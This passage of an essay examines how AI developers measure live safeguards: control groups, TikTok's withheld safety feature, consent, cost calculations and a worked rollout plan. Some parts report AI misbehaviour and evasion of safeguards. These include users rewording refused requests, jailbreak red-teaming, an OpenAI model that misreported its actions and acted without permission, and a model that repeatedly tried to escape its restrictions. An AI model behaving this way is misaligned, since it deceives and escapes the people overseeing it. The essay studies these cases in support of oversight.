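As in Twitter's test, the outcome depends on the platform's own detection, so an author who learned to disguise a threat would look reformed.

#### Checking the comparison

The design fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they land on. In support of their main result, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no unusual cluster of comments just below the cut-off. They also found no significant differences in people's behaviour before commenting, which deletion could not have affected.

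A chatbot is more exposed to this problem than Facebook was, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the request until it passes. Requests from determined misusers therefore cluster just below the cut-off. The analyst can reduce the bias by using only each account's first message near the cut-off, but attackers who practised on other accounts will remain in the data.

Facebook's estimate also applies only to comments near the deletion cut-off, so it doesn't show how deleting an explicit threat affects its author. It compares deletion with hiding, because comments just below the cut-off were usually hidden.

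This limit matters less if the developer is deciding whether to move the cut-off. In the self-harm example, the developer could compare people who scored just above the cut-off, and so saw the helpline, with people who scored just below it. If those who saw it received fewer harmful replies over the following week, that would be a reason to lower the cut-off slightly. But few cases fall close to the cut-off. A classifier that flags 0.05% of ten million queries produces 5,000 flags, and if a tenth of them are near the cut-off, the analyst has about 500 cases just above it.

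### When a developer still needs a randomized control group

| Question | Design that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How many messages would the new classifier block? | Shadow deployment |
| Does it catch more harm than the old one in the same messages? | Shadow deployment, with people reading the disagreements |
| What do people with borderline requests do after a refusal? | Natural experiment in logs |
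| Should the cut-off move slightly? | Comparison around the cut-off |
| How much does the safeguard reduce harm across all accounts, including harm that follows from users' reactions? | Randomized control group |
| Does a newly trained model lead to less harm than the old one in live use? | Randomized control group |

Kireyev accepts that an A/B test, when a developer can run one, is the better way to measure effects on a whole population. The alternatives work only where a model's behavior is inconsistent or a score is close to the cut-off, and the most dangerous requests often meet neither condition. In the self-harm example, a shadow deployment could predict how many people would see the helpline, and a comparison of cases just above and below the cut-off could show whether it helped borderline cases, but neither could establish that the classifier cut harmful replies by 30% across two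 million accounts.

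## When is it acceptable to withhold a safeguard from a control group?

A control group can show a safeguard's full effect only because its members go without the safeguard. In the self-harm example, some of them receive harmful replies that the classifier would have prevented. This kind of harm became a public controversy in the United States in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that TikTok had withheld a safety feature from about 15 million people, including a teenager who died by suicide.

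### The TikTok control group

In December 2021, TikTok announced it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. According to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in *The Headline Shook Me*, by early 2022 the company had given the changed algorithm to 90% of US users and kept the other 10% on the old one. The details come from a 14-page internal review that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. A court later sealed the review.

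The review covered the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok randomly selected his account for the control group on January 25, 2022, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). He died the following month. The reviewers examined 7,563 videos from his last two weeks. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% did break the rules. The reviewers wrote that the company's measures against filter bubbles (feeds that keep recommending similar content) "did not take effect on this user by design".

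None of this establishes that the assignment caused his death. Nobody can observe what he would have done with the other version, and the published accounts don't show how much the new algorithm reduced such videos for users who had it. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of its platform had caused users to die by suicide.

The accounts of the test's purpose differ, though one experiment can serve both purposes. The reviewers described the decision as a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and checked whether safety changes were working as intended.

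The reviewers recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping people in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update to the review warned that even a group that small left out "at least 1.8 million US users". TikTok says it has since refined its testing but did not explain how. A former leader of one of its trust and safety teams told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this control group was much too large. The former leader also said the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

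On August 19, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal called the decision "depraved" in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to TikTok's leaders. They accepted that testing a safeguard's effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok had measured whether safety reduced engagement and had included minors in the control group. They asked 13 questions, including whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand and what the experiment had found. TikTok didn't respond when Carville asked for comment on the letter. It had already told Businessweek that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

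### New York's allegations about tools that did nothing

In October 2026, a judge unsealed further claims in New York's lawsuit against TikTok. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a nonfunctional version of "Algo Refresh", a tool meant to reset a user's recommendations. According to the lawsuit, these users believed they had turned the tool on, and TikTok compared them with users of the real version to study time spent on the site and advertising revenue (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A product manager allegedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control.

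TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in practice. In a court filing quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), it confirmed that some tests keep a portion of traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

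If the allegations are true, the placebo test is harder to defend than the earlier control group. Users in the placebo test had asked for protection and believed they had it, so they had less reason to look for another remedy, such as closing the app. Patients in a placebo trial normally know that they might get the placebo. A company can avoid the deception by telling some users that they will get the tool in a week, and using them as the control group.

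### The case for having a control group

Plausible safeguards can do very little. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) describes a TikTok tool that prompted young users after 60 minutes of use a day. In the company's own tests, it cut average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Someone who saw only the announcement could easily have assumed that the tool solved the problem.

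A plausible remedy can also do serious harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Without the placebo group, doctors could have blamed the deaths on the patients' heart disease. A crisis message could similarly do harm if it led people in distress to stop talking to anyone, and counting how often the message appeared would not reveal this.

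When a release is gradual anyway, as it was for Britain's Sure Start programme, randomizing the order adds no delay. But this justifies withholding a safeguard only for as long as engineers need to check for faults. TikTok's control group stayed on the old version for up to a year after most users had the new one, and the reviewers gave measurement as the reason, rather than checking for faults.

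### Equipoise

In medical ethics, *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) argues that researchers may assign treatments by chance if the expert community genuinely disagrees about which is better for patients, a condition it calls clinical equipoise. An individual doctor may favour one treatment, as long as informed colleagues favour the other. The trial should be designed to settle the disagreement, and once it does, researchers can no longer justify withholding the better treatment.

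Equipoise can exist even when an AI safeguard performs well in offline tests. Researchers may agree that a self-harm classifier finds most dangerous conversations, yet disagree about whether the response to a flag helps people or drives them away. They have much less reason to disagree about a classifier that reliably blocks instructions for a biological weapon and rarely blocks anything else.

The disagreement also has to be about what is good for users. A company may be very unsure whether a safer feed will reduce daily use, but that is no reason to think the old feed might be better for users. This is why the senators could accept tests of effectiveness and still object to TikTok's test. TikTok gave the change to 90% of users, which suggests that it expected a benefit, although companies also launch changes whose benefits they doubt.

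The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, and allows exceptions only where patients face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. By analogy, researchers can usually withhold an unproven safeguard from a control group that keeps all its existing ones, but usually shouldn't switch off a safeguard that already works just to measure its effect. A lawsuit filed in Delaware in July 2026 compares A/B tests on young users to relaxing the seat belt standards of a child's car seat to see whether it sells better. That comparison fits removing a proven protection better than briefly delaying a new one.

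Miller and Brody (2003), in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise*, reject equipoise as the test. They argue that it wrongly applies a doctor's duty to treat patients to research, which has a different purpose. On their view, a trial needs scientific value, acceptable risks and informed consent. This view relies heavily on consent, which people in a rollout have rarely given, so it may not suit technology companies even though they aren't their users' doctors.

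### Consent and the dislike of experiments

A line in the terms of service about product testing is weak consent, because few users read it and it doesn't describe any particular risk. If developers ask each user individually, those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and telling users which version they have would also tell attackers where the weaker protection is. Children generally can't consent for themselves, and the victim of a scam written using a control account is never asked. One compromise is to ask for volunteers and randomize among them, which gives a fair comparison but only for the kind of person who volunteers.

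Public objections to a test are also hard to interpret. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital could show doctors the safety steps for inserting a catheter by printing them on their badges or hanging a poster. People often found it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone, but inappropriate to assign patients at random to find out which worked better. They objected even when there was no reason to prefer either policy, and this seemed to be partly because they believed experts should already know what works.

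*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) disputes how general Meyer and colleagues' finding is. It found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. The TikTok case doesn't fit Meyer and colleagues' finding well, because many critics would find the old feed unacceptable for everyone once a safer one existed. Their objection therefore can't be dismissed as a general dislike of experiments. But Meyer and colleagues' study does give developers a reason not to treat an untested launch as the ethically safe choice simply because it attracts fewer complaints.

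### What a control group costs

The expected extra harm from a control group, for each week it lasts, is

extra harm = number of accounts in the control group × (harm rate without the safeguard − harm rate with it)

In the self-harm example, the difference is 90 per million accounts a week. The table applies this to the product's two million accounts.

| Share of accounts in the control group | Extra accounts harmed per week | Standard error after one week, per million | Weeks needed for 80% power | Extra accounts harmed by then |
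|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 23 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 10% | 18 | 40 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 123 | 15 | 26 |

Cutting the control group from 10% to 1% reduces the weekly harm by a factor of ten but makes the estimate about three times less precise, because precision depends on the square root of the group's size. If the developer runs the test long enough to recover the lost precision, almost all of the reduction in total harm disappears. In practice, the test would take longer than calculated, because many of the same people return each week.

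Whether a control group is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, because the evidence consists of harmful events. However rare the harm is, showing at 80% power that a safeguard cuts it by 30% takes at least 26 extra cases, and showing that a safeguard halves it takes at least 16. A company might accept 26 extra poor replies that reviewers can follow up. No company could justify 16 extra cases of serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, so a control group is unacceptable for that harm even if the product has enough traffic to run one.

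Common outcomes can be measured with much smaller control groups. Suppose half of TikTok's users open the app on a given day. With a control group of 15 million, the company can measure a change in that share to within about 0.03 percentage points, and with 1.5 million, to within about 0.08. The larger group is hard to justify for measuring daily use unless the company needed to detect extremely small changes.

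#### Weighing the cost against the value of knowing

The test's value depends on how likely the safeguard is to fail. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the self-harm classifier works as expected. A 10% control group then leads to about 25 extra cases on average (90% of 28). There is also a 10% chance that the classifier does nothing, and that the test leads the developer to replace it with one that prevents 180 cases a week. On average, the test therefore prevents 18 cases for each week by which it brings the replacement forward. It prevents as many cases as it adds if the replacement comes about a week and a half sooner.

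If the developer is 99% sure, the test has to bring the replacement forward by about 15 weeks. A control group therefore becomes harder to justify as the developer's confidence grows. This calculation assumes that the test gives the right answer.

It also adds everyone's harm together, although the control group takes the risk and other people receive most of the benefit. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, it may still be unfair to impose a serious risk on someone who never agreed to it.

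### Ways to reduce the harm

TikTok's reviewers proposed limiting each person's time in the control group to seven days. If a new group of the same size replaces the old one every week, the number of unprotected people at any moment stays the same, but no one spends months in a feed that gets steadily darker. The limit helps most with harms that build up through repetition. Like any rotating holdout, though, this design can't show long-term effects.

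The developer can give minors and people at known risk the safeguard immediately and randomize only the remaining users. Suppose accounts with earlier signs of crisis make up a small share of the total but receive 60% of the harmful replies. Excluding them cuts the control group's weekly harm by 60%, but the test then needs two and a half times as many of the remaining accounts. By the end, the number of extra cases of harm is the same as it would be without the exclusion, though they happen to people who are probably less vulnerable. The test also can't establish whether the safeguard works for the excluded users, who may be the ones it was built for. Age and risk labels are imperfect, so some vulnerable people will remain in the control group.

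Before the test starts, the developer can set a sequential stopping rule and commit to giving everyone the safeguard as soon as the benefit is clear. Someone outside the product team should be able to enforce the rule, because the team may want to keep measuring. The developer should also set a date by which the test must end, since a test of a rare harm may never reach a clear result.

If a company has enough trained reviewers to follow up alerts from only a tenth of accounts each month, some accounts have to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. Oregon held such a lottery in 2008, when about 90,000 people signed up for roughly 10,000 places in its public health insurance programme. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) used it to measure the effects of coverage. The justification for a lottery depends on a real shortage, which is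 uncommon for software that a company can switch on for everyone.

A trial can compare two active safeguards, so that no group goes without one. In the Koko trial described earlier, everyone in crisis received a list of services, and only the extra exchange was randomized. A developer could likewise compare two helpline messages or two classifier thresholds. The difference between two working safeguards is usually smaller than the difference between one and none, so the test needs more people. Distinguishing a classifier that cuts self-harm replies by 40% from one that cuts them by 30% takes about 3.4 million accounts per group, compared with 494,000 to show that the weaker one works better than no classifier. The test also can't show how much either safeguard helps compared with having none.

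### What the law requires

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires informed consent for some live tests of AI, but that rule probably doesn't cover most chatbot rollouts. It applies when companies run real-world tests of high-risk systems in certain listed areas, such as hiring, education and access to credit, before the systems go on the market. The company must submit a test plan to a national authority for approval and limit the test to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and it must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Police and similar agencies can test without consent in limited circumstances.

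A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside those listed areas, and testing a new classifier on a chatbot already on sale isn't testing before market release. The Act still bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures for their safety. Neither law specifies whether a company may delay a safeguard for a randomly chosen group, so a regulator would have to decide whether the delay complied with these duties.

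In the United States, the main federal rules on consent and ethical review, known as the Common Rule, apply chiefly to research that the government conducts or funds, so they don't cover most companies' product tests. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment that changed the emotional content of 689,003 Facebook users' feeds. The journal that published the study later noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

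Companies can still face lawsuits over their tests. Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts, and their appeal is pending. In August 2026, a federal appeals court allowed many other suits against social media companies to continue. According to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures*, the court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a general immunity from being sued. It is less clear that the law protects chatbot developers at all, since their own models write the replies.

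New York accuses TikTok of deceiving consumers by describing the app as safe and misrepresenting how well its safety tools work, according to State AG Report's *New York AG’s Lawsuit Against TikTok Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Under this theory, a company that advertises a safeguard to everyone while withholding it from some users could be liable for the statement, even if no law prohibits the experiment. The court has only allowed the case to proceed. TikTok's settlement with Alabama, for up to $300 million, didn't produce a ruling on control groups either.

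The Kids Online Safety Act, which a Senate committee advanced on August 5, 2026, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. Blackburn argues that this duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. The House passed a different bill in June that includes rules for AI chatbots but leaves out the duty of care. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, reported that the Senate bill was unlikely to become law during the session because of this disagreement between the chambers.

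Until courts or legislators settle the question, a developer's own records may matter a lot. The public learned about TikTok's control group from an internal document the company had to hand over in litigation, and critics have focused on the document's mention of daily active users. A developer that keeps a control group should therefore record, before the test starts, what it doesn't know about the safeguard's benefit to users, who is excluded, how much extra harm it expects, and when everyone will get the safeguard.

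## What do AI developers publish about live safeguards, and what should a rollout report contain?

Outsiders can use a developer's control group records only if the developer publishes them. AI companies publish a great deal about their safeguards, but most of it covers tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They rarely publish an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces harm among live users.

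### What developers offer as evidence

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considers its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons sufficient. Anthropic judges the safeguards by whether they place significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It sets no numerical target because it believes nobody can yet reliably quantify this risk.

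Much of the evidence comes from red teams. In the public challenge described earlier, the four testers who got answers to all eight questions took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. All 339 testers counted had got past the classifiers on the first question, so the challenge shows how hard it is to extract all eight answers rather than just one.

Jailbreaks also seemed to weaken the answers. On Anthropic's scale for technical detail, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model that doesn't refuse. The jailbreaks scored higher on one question, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the non-refusing model's scores as consistently much higher. The testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, as Anthropic notes, so an attacker who kept going might have obtained more.

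The testers in that challenge attacked earlier classifiers. Anthropic warns that the deployed ones are smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, which may make them easier to bypass. Internal teams and outside partners then tested near-final versions. Their tests and the company's bug bounty programme, which pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, revealed a small number of potentially effective attacks. Anthropic says it has a fix for each.

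After release, Anthropic relies on more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks and on contractors to watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic's summary of the evidence lists no comparison of users with and without the live classifiers, which is reasonable for a harm this rare and severe. Some vetted customers use the models without the live classifiers, but they can't serve as a control group because Anthropic chose them for being customers it trusts.

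A June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how its members check safeguards. The summary lists internal safety teams, external red teams, access for researchers, bug bounties and exercises that set attackers against defenders, but not randomized rollouts. The report includes staged deployment as a safeguard that controls access, alongside identity checks, rather than as a way to measure whether safeguards work.

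OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers a model's path from research through internal use to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

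A drill can verify the 35 seconds. The monitoring claim is harder to interpret because it describes coverage. A monitor that covers every conversation but catches only 30% of misuse finds less than one that covers 60% of conversations and catches 80% of the misuse in them.

OpenAI publishes most of its numerical evidence in system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, released with the model in September 2026, includes fixed tests, simulated users in distress, replays of internal coding traffic and evaluations by outside groups. These all test the model's behaviour, but they do not measure how real users respond to a safeguard.

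| Developer | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks take skilled people many hours | Red teams, mostly attacking earlier classifiers |
| Anthropic | It can fix new jailbreaks quickly | Past fixes, with live monitoring to find the next ones |
| OpenAI | It monitors most uses of its models | The share of live use covered |
| OpenAI | Poor replies about self-harm fell by 65% | Live rates before and after a change |

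### A closer look at the 65% fall

The last claim in the table comes closest to what a rollout would measure. OpenAI published it in October 2025, and it compares live rates from two periods.

The estimate therefore depends on what else changed between the two periods and on whether OpenAI measured both equally well.

| Assumption | True effect of OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 65% fall |
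| The rate would have fallen by a third anyway | 48% fall |
| The rate would have risen by half | 77% fall |
| The grader misses 30% of the new version's poor replies and none of the old version's | 50% fall |
| The rate would have fallen by a third, and the grader misses 30% | 25% fall |

Other changes are unlikely to explain all of such a large fall, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

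A randomized rollout would have removed the need for assumptions about what else changed, but not for the assumption about the grader. If 3 accounts in 10,000 receive a poor reply each week, as in the self-harm example, detecting a 65% fall takes about 84,000 accounts per group for a week. About 25 accounts in the control group would have received a poor reply, compared with 9 in the treatment group. Each group would have been less than 0.02% of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025.

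OpenAI could also have learned which change helped. Its figure combines the effects of an improved model and other safeguards. Assigning the two separately would create four groups: one with both changes, one with neither, and one with each change alone. If the new model accounted for nearly all of the effect, the company could then concentrate on training.

### The model OpenAI withheld in September 2026

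On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company dropped the model to work on later ones.

The evidence came from internal testing, not a public rollout. According to Zeff, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, also attributes the decision to these two evaluations.

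A separate case in July involved a staged release, though only inside the company. GMX's *OpenAI pauses new AI model after it kept 'escaping'* reports that OpenAI halted the internal rollout of an experimental model after the model repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions. OpenAI didn't need a control group for this decision, because a single serious escape attempt is reason enough to stop. Detecting a modest change in the rate of a common fault does require a comparison.

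Experts who welcomed the September decision wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

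A live comparison could address Barez's warning. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later. If OpenAI's agents exceed their permission in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, a randomized rollout would need about 47,000 sessions per group to detect whether a new version halves that rate. Baronchelli's research suggests that agents can behave differently in groups than alone, so the developer should assign whole organizations to one version where agents work together.

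### Results with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI argue that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. They found that most companies reported only one. OpenAI reported both for o1. Google reported results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests.

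Suppose two models with safeguards each give useful help with a weapon in 2% of test requests. Without safeguards, the first would do so in 3% of requests and the second in 80%. A jailbreak that defeats the safeguards matters far more for the second model, but readers can't tell this from the published 2%.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the idea with four models. They measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

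| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would not have shown the difference between them. But the exercise doesn't measure the effect of any safeguard, because the researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, and GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than their safety training.

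Publishing test results for models without safeguards could help attackers identify the models most worth attacking, and Anthropic redacted its safeguards report partly to keep useful information from attackers. Bowen and colleagues' minimum proposal largely avoids this problem. A company would disclose only whether a model exceeds a set danger threshold, and would let government institutes test the version without safeguards under strict security.

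A rollout measures what a new safeguard adds to the existing ones, because its control group normally keeps them. It can't show what would happen without any safeguards. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, since a safeguard that adds little in live use may still be important if the others fail.

### How a developer's interests can bias a rollout

Whoever runs the test usually has a stake in the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of experts recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Those leaders also have to consider revenue and competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Updating old rules is sensible, but if a standard changes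 while results are coming in, outsiders can't tell whether a launch met it.

A developer can make a safeguard look more effective without saying anything false by choosing which outcome to report. It could report harmful replies per conversation if people have started more conversations, or per account if a few accounts produce most of the harm. It could also compare the new version with a particularly bad old one.

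A developer can bias a test in either direction by choosing when to stop it. One that wants to show a safeguard works can check the results every day and stop when chance makes them look good, while one that finds the safeguard expensive can stop too early to detect a benefit. In the self-harm example, a test that ended after one day at the 50% step would miss the real 30% fall about two times in three, and the company could then truthfully announce that it had found no significant benefit.

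Leaving results unpublished distorts the record even when every test is run honestly. Suppose many companies test a classifier that cuts harmful replies by 30%, each with 200,000 accounts per group for a week. About 43% of the tests would show a significant reduction. If companies published only those, the published tests would average roughly 65 harmful replies in the control group and 38 in the treatment group. Readers would see a 42% reduction instead of the true 30%, and none of the tests that found no significant reduction.

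### What outsiders could check

A developer can prevent much of this by filing its plan with an outside body before the first step, along with a list of every safety rollout it starts. Anyone can then see which tests have no report.

An auditor could also check the assignment. Suppose a test was meant to have equal groups, but the final data contain 1,000,000 control accounts and 996,000 treatment accounts. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 tests, so something probably removed treatment accounts from the data. The missing 4,000 could matter when the measured effect is only 90 accounts. Rerunning the hash function on the original list of accounts would show which ones disappeared.

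An auditor would need access to private conversations to check the outcome. The auditor would need to draw a random sample of the replies that the grader flagged in each group, remove the group labels, and have independent reviewers grade the replies again.

Some outsiders now have the kind of access this would require. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the next month, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

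OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, and the rules cover conflicts of interest and how to settle disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company and each assessor also agree on the scope of the work, which matters for rollouts because an assessor allowed to examine only one successful test can't discover that three others failed. The scope would have to include the full list of experiments, the assignment records and a sample of stored conversations.

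### A worked report

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a company continues training its most advanced models, although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. A rollout report could supply evidence for a similar argument about deployment.

The example below is a plan for an invented product with 2.2 million accounts that is about to add the self-harm classifier. The developer deposits it before the first step of the rollout.

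| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The effect of assignment to the classifier on the share of eligible accounts that receive at least one reply breaking the self-harm rules in a week |
| Eligible accounts | Two million adult accounts with no earlier signs of crisis |
| Unit | The person, with linked accounts assigned together |
| Steps | 1% for two days to find faults, then 50% for up to seven days. Only the 50% step counts towards the estimate |
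| Main outcome | Accounts with a reply that the grader flags and reviewers confirm without knowing the group, corrected for harmful replies the grader misses |
| Grader check | The share of 200 known harmful replies that the grader catches, in their original wording and in the new version's style |
| Side effect | Accounts that see the helpline in a conversation unrelated to self-harm, with a limit of 2 per 1,000 a week |
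| Power | About 75% for a 30% fall in harm, and about 25% for a 20% fall |
| Stopping rule | A daily sequential test at the 5% level, with day seven as the last day |
| Interference check | The control group's rate compared with the week before, and separate crisis reviewers for each group |
| Protections | The other 200,000 accounts, which belong to minors or people with earlier signs of crisis, get the classifier on day one. A safety officer outside the product team can end the test |

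The power is slightly below the usual 80% because the developer limited the test to a week. If the classifier cuts harm by 30%, delaying full rollout will expose about 150 accounts to a harmful reply that the classifier would have prevented, roughly a third of them during the 1% step. The plan includes this number so that the safety officer can judge whether the test is worth this harm.

It also commits the developer to a decision for each result.

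| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval for the change in harm is below zero, and the side effect is within its limit | Everyone gets the classifier that day, with no holdout |
| The interval is below zero, but the side effect exceeds its limit | Everyone gets the classifier with a higher cut-off, and a new test compares the two cut-offs |
| The interval still includes zero on day seven | Everyone gets the classifier if the side effect is within its limit, and the developer reports the benefit as unproven |
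| The interval is above zero | The developer withdraws the classifier that day and reviews the harmful replies |
| The grader's catch rates for the two styles differ by more than 10 percentage points | The developer replaces the grader before starting the rollout |
| The control group's rate changes by more than 20% | The developer reports the effect at the 50% step but makes no forecast for full deployment |

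Releasing the classifier after an inconclusive test is a judgement call, defensible here because a helpline banner inconveniences users little and is easy to withdraw. The same choice would be harder to defend for a safeguard that blocked many harmless requests.

Before the rollout, the grader catches 92% of the known harmful replies in their original wording and 88% in the new style, so the test can go ahead. At the 50% step, the grader flags 330 control accounts and 240 treatment accounts over seven days, and reviewers confirm 300 and 210 of these, respectively. Dividing the confirmed counts by the catch rates gives about 326 and 239, which reduces the estimated fall from 30% to 27%. The sequential interval, which includes uncertainty about the grader, runs from about −168 to −7 per million accounts and first excludes zero on day seven.

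The helpline appears for 3,000 treatment accounts. Reviewers read a random sample of 600 cases and find that 180 had nothing to do with self-harm, which implies 0.9 needless helplines per 1,000 accounts (interval 0.8 to 1.0). The control group's rate is 300 per million, close to 306 the week before, but this check could easily miss a change smaller than 20%.

The developer can report that the classifier cut harmful replies by about 27% among eligible adults in its first week, but that figure doesn't cover the 200,000 accounts that were never in the test or what people did after they closed the chat. Because harmful replies fell and the side effect stayed within its limit, the remaining million accounts get the classifier the same day under the plan.
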